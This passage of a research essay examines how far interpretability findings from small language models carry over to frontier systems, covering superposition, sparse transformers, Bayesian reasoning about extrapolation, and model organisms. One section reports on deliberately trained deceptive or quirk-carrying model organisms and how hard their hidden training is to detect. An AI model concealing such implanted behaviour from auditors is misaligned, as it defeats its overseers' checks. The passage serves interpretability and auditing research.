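Even if every neuron had one clear function, a prediction might involve too many neurons for anyone to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B performs almost as well without most of its neurons on any given token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the experts chosen for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

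inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models.

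The 7.8 per cent figure also left out a shared expert that the model uses for every token. Including it raises the share to about 18 per cent under the same rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same experts. Each neuron looks specialised because it receives only a narrow selection of text. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied, and the result there may differ.

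testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that harmful behaviour may appear in situations that nobody has seen before. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail on exactly those prompts.

### Which parts of the toy model carried over

Cammarata's findings conflict most clearly with the assumption that features occur independently. In the two-feature example, storing the features in opposite directions gives an expected loss of q/3, where q is the probability that both are active. With p = 0.1, independent features have q = 0.01 and a loss of 0.003. Features that always occur together have q = 0.1 and a loss of 0.033, slightly more than the loss from dropping one of them. By this reasoning, features that share space should seldom occur together, so a shared neuron should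 look like an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata found that when a neuron had several meanings, they were mostly related. This was also true in improved versions of an image network, trained at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories. For example, one had a neuron for cars in general, while a larger network had several neurons for particular kinds of car. Merging similar things is also a form of compression, but it leaves the neurons readable.

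The toy network also only stores features and reads them back. In its basic version, the compressed vector h doesn't pass through a non-linear function, so nothing encourages features to line up with its individual entries. Elhage and colleagues say this describes the residual stream but not the neurons of an MLP. But they also showed that a toy network can compute absolute values in superposition, so neurons can be shared.

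Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that superposition in these neurons is worthwhile. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. Linsefors expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons.

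Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If most of these neurons write different features, their directions must overlap, because at most 4,096 can be mutually perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as the case where WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when W has 14,336 columns and 4,096 rows. Neurons with clear, separate functions are therefore evidence for superposition in the residual stream, unless many of them write the same thing.

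The theory also assumes that a feature has a fixed direction and that moving further along it means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how far one moves along it. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, so the results don't show that models normally store features this way.

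The toy model's loss also differed from a language model's. It rewards accurate reconstruction of every feature, whereas a language model benefits from a feature only if it helps predict text. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses everything in them. This may partly explain why, in Korznikov and colleagues' story model, the autoencoder recovered the real vectors less well than the transcoder, which was trained to predict the MLP's outputs from its inputs.

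The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against superposition being the main reason single neurons are hard to interpret, but not against superposition existing. It may also reverse the common expectation that smaller models have more readable neurons. Eldan and Li thought small story models would have unusually readable ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons in an ordinary model trained on TinyStories. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron, then use the description to judge which new examples would activate it. It was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cammarata blames weak tools for many earlier results of this kind, so the story model's neurons may seem less readable than Qwen3-32B's because of the test rather than the model. Auditing them the way Cammarata audited Qwen's could show which explanation is right.

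## When a small-model finding is evidence about a frontier system

A researcher who finds a circuit in a story model can test coverage and convergence by training more small models. Persistence and explanatory share are harder to test, because a full test requires finding the circuit in the frontier system and measuring what it does there, which would make the story model unnecessary. Biologists who use animals to learn about people have argued about the same problem for decades.

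### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks, writing about animal experiments in the 1990s, distinguished two ways of using an animal as a model. A hypothetical analogue model suggests ideas about people, which researchers then test by other means. With a causal analogue model, researchers take what happens in the animal as evidence of what would happen in a person. LaFollette and Shanks thought animal experiments were very valuable for suggesting ideas but doubted that they could serve as evidence about people. In *Causal Disanalogy II*, they argue that evolutionary theory should lead us to expect causally relevant differences between species, and that findings in toxicology, virology and stroke research confirm this.

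Daniel Steel named the resulting puzzle the extrapolator's circle in the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To rely on rats as a guide to humans, a researcher has to know that the same mechanism operates in both. But that seems to require already knowing the human mechanism, which would make the rats unnecessary. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that simply assuming the two are alike until someone finds a difference is flawed because it makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least.

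Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages where the model and the target are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on food. They cause cancer in rats, but experimenters did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Deliberately exposing people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The early stage was similar in all three, but at a later stage mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the remaining poison bound to DNA and led to a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, without tracing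 the whole process in a living person.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out the logic using a chain of stages:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

If exposure to the poison (C) can affect cancer (Y) only through an intermediate step (E), researchers can compare the species at E alone. Any earlier difference either changes what happens at E or has no bearing on whether C causes Y.

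Khosrowi doubts that this helps with predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so researchers had an effect to explain. Suppose instead a government wants to know whether free bed nets will reduce malaria in a region that has never had them. The nets work only if people hang them over beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Since nobody in the region has a net, researchers can't tell from existing data how people there would use one.

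Most circuit research resembles the aflatoxin case more than the bed-net case. Frontier systems already continue repeated names, for example, and researchers want to know how. Researchers can also run a trained model on any prompt, whereas a government can't give out nets experimentally without starting the programme it wants to evaluate. But safety researchers often want to know about behaviour nobody has observed or systems nobody has trained yet, and then Khosrowi's objection applies.

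### Which stage of a circuit to check

Steel's method needs some changes before it works for circuits, because a claim about a mechanism is a claim about the route from cause to effect. In the aflatoxin case, the question was whether aflatoxin causes liver cancer, so it didn't matter if two species reached the same DNA damage by different routes.

Induction heads show the difference. Suppose a researcher checks only the last stage in a large model and finds a head that attends from the second "Mia" to "Fox" and raises the logit of "Fox". Both the usual induction circuit and the position-based version in GPT-2 would produce this result. To tell them apart, the researcher has to check what the earlier heads wrote at "Fox", and could do this by replacing their output there with activations from "Tom Fox ran. Mia", where a different name comes before "Fox". In the usual circuit, the induction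 head should then attend less to "Fox" because it has lost its match, while the replacement should make little difference in the position-based version.

Singh and colleagues' small models changed method in the first layer, so checking only downstream would also have missed the change. Researchers should check the stage where the rival mechanisms differ, wherever it falls in the chain.

Transformers also rarely have a bottleneck like E, because several routes can carry information to the output in parallel. For example, confirming the path Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute the last digit of a sum would not show how it gets the tens digit.

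Biologists could guess where to look because they had compared the way many different species metabolise poisons. Researchers have compared far fewer language models, but they know of some likely differences. A different number of layers or attention heads matters little, but a difference in how the models encode position matters more, and so does compressed attention like DeepSeek-V4's.

### A worked example in probabilities

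The circle is escapable because even partial evidence about the large model can change how confident someone should be. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Let M be a mechanism, and suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 that the large model uses it. If the large model does use M, the researcher expects to find M in the small model with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, the researcher still expects to find M in the small model with probability 0.4. After finding M there,

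P(large model uses M | found in small model) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

So the finding raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.46, and the large model still probably does something else. If the small model's training text separates the rival rules, as centre-embedded sentences did for English questions, and the 0.4 falls to 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

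If the large model doesn't use M, this may be because its training text contained cases where M gives the wrong prediction. The 0.4 falls if the small model was trained on similar cases, because they would have discouraged it from learning M too. Without such cases, the small model could learn M whether or not the large model does. Formulas in the corpus also raise the 0.4, because they can reward a shortcut that is useless elsewhere. Small size raises it too if every small model has to use a crude method that a larger one can replace.

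The 0.8 depends on whether the small model could learn M and whether the researcher would notice it. It is lower if M needs more layers than the small model has, if the training text rarely includes the problem M solves, or if the search method misses circuits. If it falls to 0.4 while the other number stays at 0.4, finding M in the small model is no evidence about whether the large one has it.

The starting value of 0.3 should be higher if few methods could produce the large model's behaviour, and lower if many could. Testing the large model's behaviour can also change this value. For example, if M predicts a particular mistake that the large model never makes, the researcher should lower the value before taking the small model into account.

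Finding M in five training runs on the same text is weaker evidence than five independent findings, because the runs share whatever in that text favors M. Independent runs would each double the odds, raising the probability to 0.93. But if the 0.4 comes entirely from an ambiguity in the stories that leads every run to the same rule, the four runs after the first add nothing. Retraining on a different corpus is more informative.

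Suppose the researcher then checks one decisive stage in the large model. Say the model would pass with probability 0.9 if it uses M and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that the result is otherwise independent of what happened in the small model.

| Evidence from the small model | Without the check | After passing the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| M found, but the text fits both rules | 0.46 | 0.79 |
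| M found, and the text separates the rules | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The check isn't conclusive on its own, so the small model still adds evidence. These numbers illustrate Steel's answer to the circle, because the researcher knows enough about the target to support the extrapolation but not enough to make it redundant. The probabilities are only for whether the large model uses M at all. If M would account for most of the behaviour in only half the cases where it is present, the probability that M accounts for most of the behaviour in the large model is half of 0.94, or 0.47.

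### Small models built to be simple

Simplicity can come from how researchers build a model as well as from its training text. Biologists have long bred laboratory animals to be nearly identical so that experiments give clearer results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that this can make the animals less representative, and that some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again. Building neural networks to be easy to read involves a similar trade-off between clear results and representativeness.

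In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss on the task below a target. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

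The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections, so it can be described completely. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so at the end of the text it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing Python lists to make predictions they could test. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. In simplified form, two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one opening bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Gao and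 colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long lists. They could also make it add an extra closing bracket to a flat list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment.

An ordinary model might not count brackets this way, because limiting the connections changes which methods are easy to learn. This could raise the 0.4 in the probability example. As an easy first check, anyone with access to a frontier system can give it long nested lists and comments with stray brackets. If it closes the lists correctly every time, it probably doesn't rely on this average alone. If it makes the same errors, the hypothesis is worth a test that takes more work.

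To connect sparse models with dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained the two with bridges between them, which are small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's before each attention layer and each MLP. The training also pushed the sparse model to work as a replacement for parts of the dense one. They then changed a single quantity in the sparse model and carried the change across:

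new dense activation = old dense activation + D·Δ

where Δ is the change in the sparse model and D is the bridge's translation matrix. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

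Another response to the extrapolator's circle is to train the small model to resemble its target, as bridges do. The edits are good evidence that the dense model uses the information they change. They don't establish that it uses the same nine connections as the sparse model, since different circuits could use the same information. The dense model also had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones, they don't expect to explain a whole frontier system this way. They suggest instead building bridges to a frontier system for a narrow range of important tasks, such as deception or refusing requests.

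In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues released a story model that is sparse in its activity rather than its weights, with only eight active neurons per MLP. It completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. It kept about 95 per cent of that probability with only 11 neurons left in its MLPs, and about a fifth when those 11 were removed. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and strongly reversing its signal made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to pass the same test, with a median of 12.

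These circuits are easy to read mainly because of the limit on active neurons. The sparse model scored 87 per cent on a test of how well a description of a neuron predicts what activates it, compared with 67 per cent for an equally wide model without the limit. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, but used the same random seed and order of stories for all of them, so they can't say whether another seed would produce the same 11 neurons. They also expect models of this size to be too small to have features for abstract reasoning and world knowledge.

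A change in training can have a similar effect even when the final architecture stays the same. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-million-parameter story model to predict text both normally and with all but a few of its neurons and heads switched off. After training, the researchers removed the switching mechanism, leaving an ordinary transformer. Its circuit for the indirect-object task was more localised than in a story model trained the usual way, although its overall activity was higher. A compact circuit in a small model may therefore reflect how the model was trained.

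### Test models that are too easy to read

Safety researchers call a language model a "model organism" when they have deliberately trained it to behave in an unwanted or odd way. Because they know what behaviour they trained in, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. Model organisms are usually larger than story models, but they raise the same problem of transfer, because a tool that works on a model organism might not work on a system that acquired the behaviour by accident.

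*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its method subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's, using the first few tokens of unrelated text:

δ = h(altered) − h(original)

The average difference often showed what the extra training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent that could see these clues was over 30 times better at identifying the specific details of the training than agents that could only talk to the models. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training removed most of the clue, so a model that picked up a bad habit during broad training might leave no such clue.

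In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They trained 61 model organisms with about one billion parameters each, using seven techniques, and then trained 96 more to imitate them. A summary of an earlier version of the work describes three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted each model's training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also tried a more realistic technique, mixing examples of the quirk into the model's ordinary later training so that the examples made up less than 2.5 per cent of the data.

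Some models showed a quirk equally often, yet tools still found it much easier to detect in some of them than in others. The difference depended on the quirk, the training objective, the base model and how researchers generated the training examples. A technique that hid one quirk well could leave another easy to find. The more realistic technique and imitation both often produced models that were harder to interpret. Mixing in unrelated examples did not reliably help, contrary to what the study of activation differences had found. Changing the order of the training data made relatively little difference.

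The quirks were harmless and the models small, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to frontier systems. The researchers also acknowledge that models matched on how often a quirk appears may still differ in other behaviour. But the result is a reason to doubt tests of a tool on only one model organism. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that training a behaviour into a model can damage it in unrelated ways and make it less like any system a company would release. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* reports building a collection of deceptive models and judges them too simple for the results to transfer even to current frontier systems, though the lessons about method might.

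### Four uses of a small model

How closely a model has to resemble its target depends on what researchers use it for. Doctors once used rabbits, and later frogs, as pregnancy tests because the animals responded to human hormones. The test relied only on that response, so a rabbit's pregnancy didn't have to resemble a woman's. *Evaluating animal models* objects to LaFollette and Shanks's two categories and proposes classifying animal models by how researchers use them. Small language models have at least four uses, each with its own requirements.

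| Use | Condition | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Training, not the search for a circuit, produced the mechanism | Run the same search on a network with random weights, and test the circuit where rival mechanisms disagree |
| Source of hypotheses | The idea predicts something about the large model that its rivals don't | Write prompts on which the predictions differ |
| Test of a tool | The researcher knows the right answer independently of the tool | Repeat the test on models trained in several different ways |
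| Direct evidence | All four premises hold for this mechanism | Test each premise separately, starting with the stage where rivals differ |

A single model is enough to prove that a mechanism can exist. A sparse transformer that tracks nested lists by averaging proves that training can produce this method, even if no other model uses it. The toy networks in the superposition research proved that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. The usual mistake is to treat such a proof as a statement about what most models do.

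A small model can be a useful source of hypotheses even when some of them are wrong. The modular-addition network was a poor guide to how Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions, but a good guide to how the neurons that do the adding are grouped. Ruling out a wrong hypothesis takes one test on the large model. The greater danger is that researchers look only for what small models have led them to expect.

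A failed test of a tool is usually more informative than a successful one. If a tool fails under favourable conditions, as the sparse autoencoder did on Korznikov and colleagues' story model, there is little reason to trust it where nobody can check the answer. The transcoder still outperformed the autoencoder when the researchers changed the number of active features and the rule for selecting them, which is a reason to prefer transcoders but not to assume that they recover a frontier system's features well. A tool may also fail because of some oddity of the test model, so it helps to test it on several.

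A small-model finding needs the most support when it is used as direct evidence about a frontier system. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in a story model that resolves "she" by attending to the most recently named girl. The researcher could check the premises as follows.

1. *Coverage.* Add stories with two girls in which "she" often refers to the one named first, and retrain the model. If the circuit disappears, it depended on the stories being simple.
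2. *Convergence.* Retrain with several random seeds and on a second corpus, and compare what the heads do instead of which layer they are in.
3. *Persistence.* Find the corresponding heads in open models of increasing size, including a mixture-of-experts model and one that has had reinforcement learning. Swap the order of the girls' names in their activations and see whether the answer changes.
4. *Explanatory share.* Remove those heads from the largest model available, and measure how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappears.

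The coverage and convergence steps require only small training runs, and the others require no training. Researchers can still use a circuit that fails a step to form hypotheses. Passing all four steps would be good evidence about models similar to the largest one tested. For a closed frontier system, people outside the company can add only behavioural tests, such as stories in which the rule "last girl named" gives the wrong answer.

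### Why not study the large model?

One objection to small-model research is that researchers could study large models directly, as some already do. Anthropic has traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, and anyone can download open models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The probability example supports the objection when good direct tests exist. Suppose a test on the large model is 50 times likelier to succeed if the model uses M than if it doesn't. A success raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.96. If a researcher had also found M in a small model with ambiguous text, the probability would be 0.98. That difference would rarely justify months of work on a story model. For questions about what one particular system does, researchers with access to that system should start with it, and others should start with the most similar open model they have the resources to study.

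But studying large models still requires extrapolation. Most researchers can't see inside the leading systems, so they have to infer how closed models work from open ones. Companies also replace their systems frequently, and a circuit in this year's model may not exist in next year's. These gaps are smaller than the one between a story model and DeepSeek-V4, but researchers still have to ask which stages are likely to differ. Until a company has trained its next system, they can examine only earlier and smaller models.

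Tools are also hard to test on large models, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a tool that gave a simple explanation of such a model would be wrong, and researchers would need test cases with known answers to find out that the tool tends to oversimplify.

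Small models can also be retrained many times, an advantage that better tools for studying large models would not remove. To learn why a mechanism forms, researchers have to repeatedly change the training text and retrain the model. Qin and colleagues could show that copied statements determine which rule a model uses for questions because their models were small enough to train dozens of times. It would be impractical to train DeepSeek-V4 that often to test the effect of moving relative clauses in its training text.
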